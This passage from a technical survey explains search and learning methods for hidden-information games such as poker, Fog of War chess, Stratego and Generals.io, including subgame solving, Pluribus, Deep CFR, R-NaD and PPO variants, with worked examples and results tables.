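Solving is usually the hardest step, because a program cannot leave out the hands it knows it does not hold. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player with two kings. If the search includes only deals in which the player has those kings, the simulated opponent plays as if they were face up. The search therefore has to cover every combination of the two players' hands, and hold'em has 1.6 million of them. Poker programs use shortcuts that make the work grow with the number of hands instead of the number of combinations, but these depend on the structure of poker. Schmid lists the number of states within a public state as a basic limit on both re-solving and value networks.

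### Why common knowledge is hard to compute

In poker, everyone sees every bet and every face-up card, so a program can easily list the deals that remain possible. When players also make private observations during the game, a player has to consider what the opponent might believe, what the opponent might think the player believes, and so on. The common-knowledge set is the smallest set of histories that all players commonly know to contain the true one.

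*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) uses a number game to show how large the common-knowledge set can be. A dealer picks a whole number *n* between 1 and *N*. One player learns *n*/2 and the other learns (*n* + 1)/2, both rounded down. If *n* is 4, the first player knows that it is 4 or 5, and the second knows that it is 3 or 4. The first player has to allow for 5, in which case the second would think it was 5 or 6. If it were 6, the first player would think it was 6 or 7, and the chain continues up to *N*. It also runs down to 1, so the common-knowledge set contains all *N* numbers, even though each player has narrowed *n* down to at most two.

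Fog of War chess produces similar chains. Zhang and Sandholm compare two positions after two moves by each side:

- White has knights on c3 and h3, and Black has advanced pawns to g5 and d5.
- White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on h3, and Black has a pawn on e5 and the queen on h4.

Both players can tell these two positions apart, because each player's own pieces are placed differently in them. Yet a chain of nine steps connects the positions, and each step links two positions that one of the players cannot tell apart. If the first position is the true one, everyone knows that the second is not, and everyone knows that everyone knows this. The statement stays true with eight repetitions of "everyone knows" but is false with nine, so the players do not have common knowledge that the second position is impossible.

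A computer search found that the shortest connection is nine steps. Nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether two positions belong to the same common-knowledge set, and in the worst case a program might have to list the whole set.

### Leaving out distant possibilities

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, cuts these chains short. In the simplest version, the program recalculates its policy only for the histories it currently considers possible and keeps its old policy everywhere else. In the number game, a first player who knows that *n* is 4 or 5 has to consider only the numbers from 3 to 6, because the opponent believes either "3 or 4" or "5 or 6".

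Safe subgame solving guarantees that the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, and the program gives up this guarantee. Suppose the program sees a random number from 1 to 100 that its opponent does not see, and the two then play matching pennies. The opponent wins a chip if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The program's blueprint picks heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so an opponent who always picks heads wins 0.04 chips per game on average.

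If the number is 37, the program treats its policy for the other 99 numbers as fixed. Its best correction is to always pick tails at 37, which lowers its overall rate of heads from 52% to 51.48%. But it makes the same correction whichever number comes up, so it picks tails every time. An opponent who always picks tails then wins one chip per game.

Zhang and Sandholm offer three ways to limit this risk:

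- The program can add each new solution to its blueprint but use it only in later games. Exploitability then never increases.
- It can recalculate only at selected information sets, chosen so that the opponent can always tell them apart.
- It can recalculate everywhere and accept a weaker guarantee, that no equilibrium policy of the opponent can exploit it. In the example, the opponent's only equilibrium policy is an even mixture, which wins nothing against a player who always picks tails. To profit, the opponent has to play a policy that is itself exploitable.

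In tests on medium-sized practical games, the method always reduced exploitability, even without these precautions. The pennies game shows that this is not guaranteed in other games.

### Obscuro

Obscuro uses a variant of this method that also recalculates the program's policy in positions that only the opponent considers possible. It drops a position once it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled the position out. A move goes as follows:

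1. Obscuro lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually fewer than a million.
2. It draws a few hundred of them at random and combines them with the search tree from its previous move.
3. It solves this tree with a predictive version of CFR+ while adding new positions to it. The ordinary chess program Stockfish 14 evaluates these positions.
4. When time runs out, it picks a move at random from at most three candidates, or plays its top choice if it does not consider its new policy safe.

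Stockfish evaluates a position as if both players could see the whole board, but in a game of hidden information a position has no value of its own. Zhang and Sandholm argue that this problem matters less in Fog of War chess than in poker, because players gain and lose information quickly and a position's value depends mostly on where the pieces are.

Obscuro can bluff because it also considers positions that only its opponent thinks are possible. In one game, playing White, it captured with a bishop on a square it knew Black was defending. Black could not recapture without risking the queen, because White's queen might have been protecting the bishop.

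| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| People rated between 1450 and 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% |

Obscuro, running on a desktop computer with six processor cores, is the first program to play Fog of War chess better than any human. It beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. Between equal players, a result at least this lopsided would have a 1.2% chance. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, a fast time control that is usual for this game.

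Part of Obscuro's strength comes from Stockfish. With a simple evaluation that counted only material and visible squares, Obscuro scored 18% against the full version. But that weaker version still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so the improved search also helped. Obscuro scored 58% against a version without the recalculation at positions that only the opponent considers possible. None of these matches measures exploitability, which nobody can calculate for a game of this size.

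### Beliefs without probabilities

Obscuro's belief is a list of positions with no probabilities attached. It assigns probabilities only during search, where half of the weight on the opponent's possible situations comes from how the opponent would have played in the previous solution, and the other half is spread evenly. Over 10,000 games, the version with this weighting scored 53.3% against one that spread all the weight evenly.

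*Modeling Uncertainty* (Morenville and Piette, 2025) tested more directly whether programs need probabilities. Its program keeps a list of possible identities for each hidden piece and removes those that the rules exclude. In Stratego, for example, a piece that moves cannot be a bomb or the flag. If the opponent has two unknown pieces left, a soldier and the flag, and one of them moves, the other must be the flag. A second version adds estimated probabilities to the same list.

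Each pair of programs played 1,000 games in Goofspiel and in a small version of Stratego with five pieces per side. With the same search method, the version with probabilities won between 50.1% and 50.9% of its games against the version without. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the probabilities gave no large advantage. The search method mattered much more in Goofspiel, where programs that built a search tree won about 80% of their games against programs that did not.

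However, the added probabilities only reflect how many arrangements of the pieces are consistent with the rules, not how an opponent would play with each arrangement, which is the main evidence in poker. In Kuhn poker, for example, when a player with the queen faces a bet, both versions would put the chance of a jack at 50%, whereas it is 25% under equilibrium play. The experiment therefore shows that counting arrangements adds little to listing them, but it does not measure how much a program gains from modelling the opponent's policy.

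### Learning a smaller game

Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, makes the subgame smaller by merging information sets. Unlike Libratus, it learns from simulated games which sets to merge. One network sorts each player's information sets in a public state into a limited number of groups. Other networks learn which actions are available in each group and what happens next. During play, LAMIR uses these networks to build a small subgame and solves it with DeepStack's continual re-solving. It does not need the rules of the game during play, which removes another limit that Schmid describes.

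If there are *L* groups per player and at most |*A*| actions each, a search that looks *D* moves ahead contains at most

$$\sum_{d=0}^{D} L^2\,|A|^{2d}$$

positions. With ten groups, 15 actions and a depth of one, that is 22,600. Without merging, some decisions in the games they tested would involve more than 10¹⁸ states.

Those games were versions of Goofspiel with hidden bids. The opponent was regularised Nash dynamics, a self-play method that trains a policy network and does not search. The table gives LAMIR's win rates for two ways of grouping information sets.

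| Cards per player | Grouped by legal actions | Grouped by similar policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 54% | 62% |
| 13 | 61% | 58% |
| 15 | 80% | 62% |

LAMIR won more than half its games in every case, so searching over merged information sets can help even when the full subgame is far too large to search. But neither grouping was consistently better, and the designer still has to choose one.

Kubíček and Lisý could measure exploitability only in small games. There, LAMIR was less exploitable than its opponent if it had enough groups. LAMIR's model has no chance events, so it does not suit poker. Merging information sets can also make a player forget what it knew, and CFR's convergence proof requires perfect recall. An extension of the proof covers the Goofspiel experiments but not Stratego or dark chess. Other Stratego programs do not use a public belief state.

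### More than two players

In six-player hold'em, each player still has only 1,326 possible hands, so a program can store six separate ranges as 7,956 numbers. But there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ ways to deal the six hands, and the size of a subgame grows exponentially with the number of players.

Extra players also weaken the case for playing an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum average result, because one opponent's mistake can help another opponent and hurt the player. And if each player computes an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form one. In an example from Brown and Sandholm (2019), each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player takes a place from a different arrangement, the players will probably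 not be evenly spaced.

Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in such games either. Brown and Sandholm's goal for their six-player program, Pluribus, was therefore to beat top professionals consistently instead.

### Choosing among continuation policies

Pluribus searches without a value network that takes beliefs as input. It uses a version of depth-limited solving, a two-player method developed by Brown and colleagues. In the original method, the opponent chooses one of several policies for the rest of the game wherever the search stops, and must make the same choice in all histories they cannot tell apart.

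In rock-paper-scissors with double points whenever either player picks scissors, a one-step search by player 1 stores three values for each action:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 always plays rock | Player 2 always plays paper | Player 2 always plays scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The solver finds the mixture of rows that does best when player 2 picks the worst column for it. This equilibrium mixture is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. The values in the table do not depend on player 1's probabilities, so the program needs to calculate them only once.

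The result depends on which policies the designer includes. Without the scissors column, the solver would choose 80% paper and 20% scissors, with an expected win of 0.4 points per game. A real opponent who played scissors would beat it by an average of 1.6 points per game. In poker, even a few policies give the opponent many possible strategies, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. Ten policies at 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

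Brown and colleagues tested this by having their program respond to a bet of three quarters of the pot, a size missing from its abstraction. With only one policy at the limit, the program was more exploitable than one that rounded the bet to a nearby size. With 16, it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet.

Their program Modicum used ten policies in the first betting round of hold'em and four in the second. The table shows its results in mbb/game, with 95% confidence intervals.

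| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one policy at the limit | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several policies | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Modicum estimated values in the second round by playing out sample hands. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the samples with a small neural network. It had 34 inputs and four outputs, whereas a hold'em network that takes beliefs as input needs more than 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. This version lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/game, so using the smaller network meant some loss of strength.

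### How Pluribus searched

In Pluribus, every player still in the hand chooses a continuation policy, including Pluribus itself. In the two-player version, only the opponent had this choice, which made the program play too cautiously. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the four options. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding folds 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%.

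Pluribus still uses explicit beliefs at the start of each search. It keeps a range for every player and updates it with Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round, assuming that the others have played as it would have. This method is called unsafe subgame solving. To reduce the risk of an exploitable policy, each search starts from the beginning of the current betting round and allows for the other players having changed their policies since then. The unsafe method was about four times as fast as safe subgame solving, because good players fold most hands immediately and the program can ignore those hands later.

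Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In the first, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude.

| Experiment | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed *p*-value |
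| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The first result alone is moderate evidence, since a two-tailed test would give a *p*-value of about 0.056. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals. They also show that self-play and search can work well in a game where the theory guarantees very little.

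### Computing power compared

Pluribus needed far less computing power than most earlier programs. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the server would have cost about $144.

| Program | Core hours before play | Hardware during play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libratus | 12 to 15 million | 1,400 cores |
| Cepheus (limit hold'em) | 7.9 million | looks up a stored policy |
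| Baby Tartanian8 | 2 million | looks up a stored policy |
| DeepStack | over 1 million | one graphics card |
| Slumbot (2018) | 250,000 | looks up a stored policy |
| Pluribus (six players) | 12,400 | 28 cores |
| Modicum | 700 | 4 cores |

Carnegie Mellon University, where Libratus's designers worked, says the program used about 15 million core hours. The designers' breakdown adds up to about 12 million, excluding experiments. ReBeL does not fit into the table because it relied on graphics processors, using 720 of them to generate training data alone.

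Brown and Sandholm credit most of the saving to depth-limited search, which they estimate cut the computation and memory needed for six-player poker by a factor of at least 100,000. Faster versions of CFR saved much less. The search corrected the blueprint during play, so the blueprint could be crude, with only 200 groups of hands in each round after the first.

DeepStack took more computation than Modicum largely because its network had to learn equilibrium values for any pair of ranges. Modicum only needed the values of a few policies against its blueprint, and Brown and colleagues estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as much work as computing a best response. But Modicum and Pluribus need a reasonable blueprint for the whole game before they can search. A network that takes beliefs as input can learn without one, which is an advantage in self-play,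 when no good policy exists yet.

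## Neural policies that hold no explicit belief

A policy only has to turn what a player has seen into action probabilities. In Kuhn poker, six numbers describe a player's equilibrium policy, and none of them is a belief. When a game has too many information sets for a table, a neural network can replace it, taking the player's own observations as input. The program then never has to list the hands an opponent might hold.

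The network still has to act as if it had the right belief. Suppose it trains on hands of Kuhn poker against an opponent who always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three, and it learns to predict the result of calling a bet with the queen. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise. A network that minimises squared error will predict the average, −1 chip. This matches the expected value calculated with Bayes' rule, which gives the jack a 25% probability. The network never calculates that 25%. Its prediction reflects how often each result came up in training, so its implicit belief is right only for opponents who play like those in training.

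### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play is a method from the 1950s in which each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. The best responses can keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games their average approaches an equilibrium.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) combined fictitious self-play with neural networks. In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), one network learns a best response by reinforcement learning. A second network learns to imitate the first one's past behaviour, stored in memory, and so approximates the average policy. In Leduc hold'em, NFSP approached an equilibrium while common reinforcement-learning methods diverged. In limit hold'em, it performed nearly as well as the strongest programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge of poker.

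The main drawback of this family is that it is slow. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that fictitious play can need many rounds, each of which is a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

### Deep CFR

Ordinary CFR stores a total regret for every action at every information set. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* replaces this table with a network. Each iteration of Deep CFR goes as follows:

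1. The program explores a fixed number of parts of the game by external sampling, which tries all of one player's actions.
2. It stores the regrets from these samples in a memory, together with what the player had seen.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict regrets, using samples from all iterations so far.
4. Regret matching turns the predictions into the next policy.
5. A second memory stores the policies, so that another network can learn their average at the end.

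The network predicts the average regret instead of the total. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) explains that this does not change the strategy, because the two differ by a factor that is the same for every action at an information set, and regret matching depends only on the proportions between the actions' regrets. Weighting samples from iteration *t* by *t* turns the method into linear CFR, which works better.

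If the memory is large enough, then with high probability the network increases the average regret by at most a constant times the square root of its prediction error. Deep CFR also needs a simulator that can return to a situation and try another action. Versions that learn from single playthroughs have noisier training data, as outcome sampling does.

The method does not depend on neural networks. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) replaced them with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The boosted trees reached lower exploitability than the networks in all five hidden-information games tested, from Kuhn poker to a version of limit hold'em with two betting rounds. Milec and colleagues suggest that trees work better with the noisy, shifting targets that CFR produces.

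### Why plain self-play cycles

NFSP and Deep CFR both need an extra network or memory to recover an average policy. Policy-gradient methods are simpler. They play games with the current network and raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. But the current policy may never converge.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call such games non-transitive, because beating an opponent who beats a third player does not imply beating the third. Suppose a policy plays against itself and updates by

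$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_t(a)\, e^{\eta\, q_t(a)},$$

where *q*(*a*) is the average payoff of action *a* against the current policy and η is the step size. The three payoffs always add up to zero, since each action beats one other and loses to one other. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities therefore never changes. This product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, so a policy that starts anywhere else can only circle around the equilibrium. With larger steps, the product shrinks and the policy spirals outwards.

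*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) shows that learning can also circle endlessly in a class of sequential games with hidden information. It finds that changing the rewards can make learning converge, though to a slightly different equilibrium.

### Magnetic mirror descent

One such change is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. Its update is

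$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

KL is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. The first term favours actions with high payoffs, the second keeps the policy near the magnet ρ, and the third limits the size of the step. The solution is

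$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Setting α = 0 gives the update that cycles. The table compares α = 0 with α = 0.5 in rock-paper-scissors, using a step size of 1 and a magnet that plays each action equally often.

| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors without a magnet | Rock, paper, scissors with a magnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
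| 4 | 21%, 61%, 18% | 31%, 39%, 30% |
| 9 | 14%, 10%, 76% | 33%, 32%, 35% |

After nine updates, an opponent could win 0.65 points per game from the first policy but less than 0.03 from the second. The exponent 1/(1 + αη) damps the cycle because it reduces every difference from the magnet a little at each step.

In most games the magnet is not an equilibrium, so a fixed penalty pulls the policy away from the equilibrium of the original game. The entropy bonus in regularised belief games has the same effect. To remove this bias, a program can gradually lower α or let the magnet follow the policy. In Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and two other small games, both approaches did as well as CFR or better, but CFR+ did best.

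Sokota and colleagues proved that the method approaches the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast if the step size is small enough. For games with several decisions, their proof covers a version that updates a player's whole strategy at once. Updating each information set separately is closer to what a network does, and it also converged in their tests, but the proof does not cover it. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can reach a regularised equilibrium in such games. The proof applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

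### Regularised Nash Dynamics and DeepNash

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) also uses a reference policy, but replaces it from time to time. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Change the rewards. Player *i* pays a penalty for choosing actions more often than the reference policy does, and receives the opponent's penalty:

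$$\tilde r^{\,i} = r^i - \alpha \log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{ref}}(a^i)} + \alpha \log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{ref}}(a^{-i})}$$

2. Let both players learn in this modified game until their policies stop changing. They follow the replicator dynamics, which raise the probability of an action at a rate proportional to its advantage over the policy's average:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\pi^i(a) = \pi^i(a)\Big[Q^i(a) - \sum_b \pi^i(b)\,Q^i(b)\Big]$$

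3. Make the resulting policies the new reference and start again.

Here *Q* is an action's expected payoff in the modified game. The penalties cancel between the players, so the modified game is still zero-sum, and it has exactly one resting point.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. They start from a reference that picks heads 99.9% of the time and use α = 0.2. The first row of results below is theirs, and the other two follow from the same equations.

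| Round | Player who wants to match: heads | Player who wants to differ: heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

Each resting point is an equilibrium only of the modified game, but the sequence of these points approaches the equilibrium of matching pennies, which is playing heads and tails with equal probability.

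DeepNash applied R-NaD to Stratego, where a range would need more than 10³³ entries. Its network receives its own pieces, the last 40 moves and the types that each piece could still be, given what both players have seen. The rules exclude some types, but DeepNash assigns no probabilities to those that remain, and it does not search. The network learned to arrange the pieces before the game and to move them. Its output gave every move some probability, including blunders, so Perolat and colleagues trained it to drop very unlikely moves and filtered out obvious mistakes during play.

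In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. This put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs, which had played at amateur level. Ataraxos, which adds search during play, has since surpassed it and reached superhuman strength.

### Keeping the reference up to date

If a moving reference lags too far behind the policy, the penalty can pull the policy back towards an outdated, exploitable version of itself. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a running average of past policies with R-NaD's reference, a copy of the policy that is replaced every *K* updates. The copy's lag rises from zero to *K* and then drops back, so its peak is twice its average, while an exponential running average has a nearly constant lag.

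In Savcı's experiments, whether training collapsed depended on the peak lag. When both methods had an average lag of 100 updates, 10 of 40 runs collapsed with periodic copies and none did with the running average. Shortening *K* also prevented the collapses. But the two methods' best results were about equal, and their collapse rates did not differ significantly over the full range of settings.

Savcı proved that the method converges if the policy starts close enough to an equilibrium, and conjectured that it converges from any starting policy if the pull towards the policy's average is weak. When the pull was too strong, the policy and its average sometimes converged to the same exploitable policy.

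Other recent proofs cover simple games in which each player makes one simultaneous choice. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) derives convergence rates for the latest policy produced by a form of regret matching that needs no tuning, and these rates matched those measured in 240 random games. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies players who see only sampled payoffs and the opponent's actions, as in self-play. None of these results guarantees that a large network will converge in a game such as Stratego.

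### Generic methods compared with specialised ones

The update in magnetic mirror descent resembles that of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much one update can change an action's probability. PPO usually includes a bonus for random play, which has a similar effect to a magnet that gives every action the same probability. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO would work well in games with hidden information if properly tuned.

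They wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets. Four were versions of noughts and crosses and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves, and the fifth was Liar's Dice. They tested 50 settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, then trained the best five again from ten new random starts. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

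| Type of method | Algorithms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic policy gradients | PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | lowest exploitability, roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | R-NaD | close in some games, usually worse |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | close in some games, usually worse |
| Best responses to a growing set of policies | PSRO | mostly uncompetitive |
| CFR with networks | ESCHER | uncompetitive in every game |

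This helps to explain PPO's earlier reputation. In tests by Sokota and colleagues, PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with training, but they had tuned only their own method and left PPO at its default settings. When Rudolph and colleagues gave PPO the stronger randomness bonus from that work, the difference between the two methods largely disappeared.

The results do not settle the question for all games. Four of the five games are similar, and each specialised family had only one representative, with Deep CFR not among them. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that they had a hypothesis to defend while tuning the rival methods, and they published their code so that others could look for better settings. The comparison covers methods that learn from sampled play, so it does not show that PPO can replace tabular CFR where a table fits in memory. Rudolph and colleagues used tabular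 CFR to compute the near-equilibrium opponents for their matches.

### Noise from random play

In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) found a weakness in how PPO evaluates actions. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the changes in estimated value over the rest of the game.

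In matching pennies, suppose the first player picks heads and the second picks either side with equal probability. The true advantage of heads is zero. But each game ends in a win or a loss, and GAE can attribute that result to the first player's choice instead of the second player's random pick, even if its value estimates are perfect. This noise fades in chess as the policy becomes less random, but it remains in games with hidden information because equilibrium play there usually stays random.

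Fan and Farina's method, Q-boosting, trains a critic network to estimate the value of every action. It then averages over the actions a player could have taken instead of relying on the one they took. In the example, an accurate critic gives heads an advantage of exactly zero. The critic receives all the hidden information during training, but the policy never does. Training the critic this way is valid because a complete history has a definite average result once both policies are fixed.

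In three of the games used by Rudolph and colleagues, Q-boosting lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of four other policy-gradient methods, while using about 5% more computation. It also beat the previous best program for dou dizhu after a similar amount of training. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina's program beat Slumbot without search, by 33 ± 19 mbb/game over a million hands. Fan and Farina do not consider this a decisive win. ReBeL, which uses explicit beliefs and search, had beaten Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/game.

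### Generals.io

Policy gradients have also worked in Generals.io, a much larger game in which players build armies on a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only their own squares and the adjacent ones, plus a scoreboard with each side's total army and land.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. The network played only against the current version of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. An untrained network almost never finds the enemy general by chance, so training started with the generals close together and moved them apart in stages. The network's input included a record of earlier sightings and the opponent's scoreboard totals over the last 512 turns.

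For the public ladder, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters. In direct games, the averaged network typically beat the latest version by 65 rating points, which means it won about 59% of them.

The program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first score is overwhelming evidence that the program was the better player. The second is weaker evidence, because a program only equal to its opponent would score at least that well 3.2% of the time. Each turn lasts half a second, so part of the program's advantage may come from speed.

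Straka and colleagues also looked for an implicit belief inside the network. They found that one attention head (a component that determines which parts of the input influence the output) seemed to follow the enemy general's likely position. They divided the map into 64 patches and checked where this head's attention was strongest.

| Stage of the game | On the general's patch | On it or next to it |
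| --- | --- | --- |
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General visible | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The attention narrowed as evidence came in, much as an explicit probability map would. In one game, it moved away from nearby locations when no attack came, possibly because an enemy that close would already have arrived. But Straka and colleagues chose this head because it tracked the general best of the 56 heads, and they did not test whether the network's moves depend on it.

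### Biased starting positions

Because an implicit belief comes from the training games, changing where those games start can distort it. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions in recorded play. This helps in long games, where an untrained program rarely reaches the important decisions. In a version of Goofspiel where making a bid required walking 20 squares without a mistake, a program trained by ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, while one trained from recorded positions improved steadily.

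They also built a small game in which the recorded positions do harm. Each player picks A or B, and player 2 cannot see player 1's choice. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 picks A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 1 | −10 |

In equilibrium, both players pick A with probability 11/13, or about 85%. At that rate, A and B are equally good for player 2.

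Now suppose the recorded players chose at random, and every training game starts from a random recorded position. Half the games start at the beginning, and the other half start after player 1's recorded move. Even if the learning player 1 always picks A, player 2 faces A in only 75% of games. B is then always better for player 2, and player 1's best reply is always A. In the original game, an opponent who knows either policy can win a point from it every time. In the experiments, exploitability stayed above 0.7 when all games started from recorded positions.

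The proposed correction adds one bit to both players' observations to show whether the game started from a recorded position. Training mixes recorded and normal starts, and in real play the bit always indicates a normal start. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this training game includes an equilibrium of the original game, because the two kinds of start no longer share an information set. The network can still apply skills learned from one kind of start to the other.

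The correction largely removed the bias in their example when half the games started normally. But in the hard versions of Goofspiel, the program learned little from normal starts, and training only from recorded positions worked better. Without the correction, there was little bias in either Goofspiel or Kuhn poker, so the risk of bias depends on the game and on who played the recorded games.

### What replaces a measure of exploitability

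Leaving out explicit beliefs saves a great deal of memory and computation. The Generals.io network has about 15 million parameters and can choose a move on a laptop processor within half a second.

However, the exploitability of such a policy is much harder to check. The programs by Rudolph and colleagues take 30 to 90 seconds to calculate exploitability in their five games, but Perolat and colleagues consider even one player's best response in Stratego computationally out of reach. Local best response, which exposed large weaknesses in poker programs, does not help either, because it needs the program's exact range, which is impractical to compute when there are too many hidden possibilities for explicit beliefs.

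Researchers can instead freeze a policy and train a new opponent to beat it, as Sokota and colleagues did for 10 million steps in two games. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since the policy may look strong because the opponent learned badly. Matches against people have the same limitation. Someone who plays the Generals.io program 256 times has a chance to find its weaknesses, but DeepNash's opponents had little chance to find its weaknesses in 50 ranked matches over two weeks.

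## Belief networks and policy improvement at decision time

A policy network can make obvious mistakes even when very little is still hidden. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) gives an example from Battleships, in which players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at each other's squares. On a 5 × 5 board, the opponent's remaining ship could be in only two places, which together covered five squares. A network trained for three days with R-NaD, DeepNash's learning method, fired at one of those squares less than 45% of the time.

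Their program, SePoT, avoids such mistakes by searching during play. It follows its policy network until the subgame is small enough to list, with at most 25,000 or 100,000 histories. Then it builds a gadget game and solves it with CFR+. It works out its own range by using the policy network to calculate how likely it would have been to play the same way with every other arrangement of its ships. A second network estimates what the opponent can expect with each arrangement. This lets SePoT start searching at any point in the game, whereas DeepStack has to search from the first decision because each search uses values from the one before.

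With the larger limit, SePoT's average reward against the policy network alone was 0.84 per game on a 5 × 5 board and 0.42 on a 7 × 7 board. In Goofspiel it was below 0.04, because most subgames were too large to search. Stratego starts with more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program that searched only when few hidden states remained possible would play most of the game without search. Later programs draw a random sample of the hidden states instead of listing them all.

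### The belief network in Ataraxos

A belief network is a neural network trained to generate likely hidden states from what a player has seen. Sokota and colleagues trained one for Ataraxos, their Stratego program. The training data come from self-play, where the simulator stores the identity of every piece.

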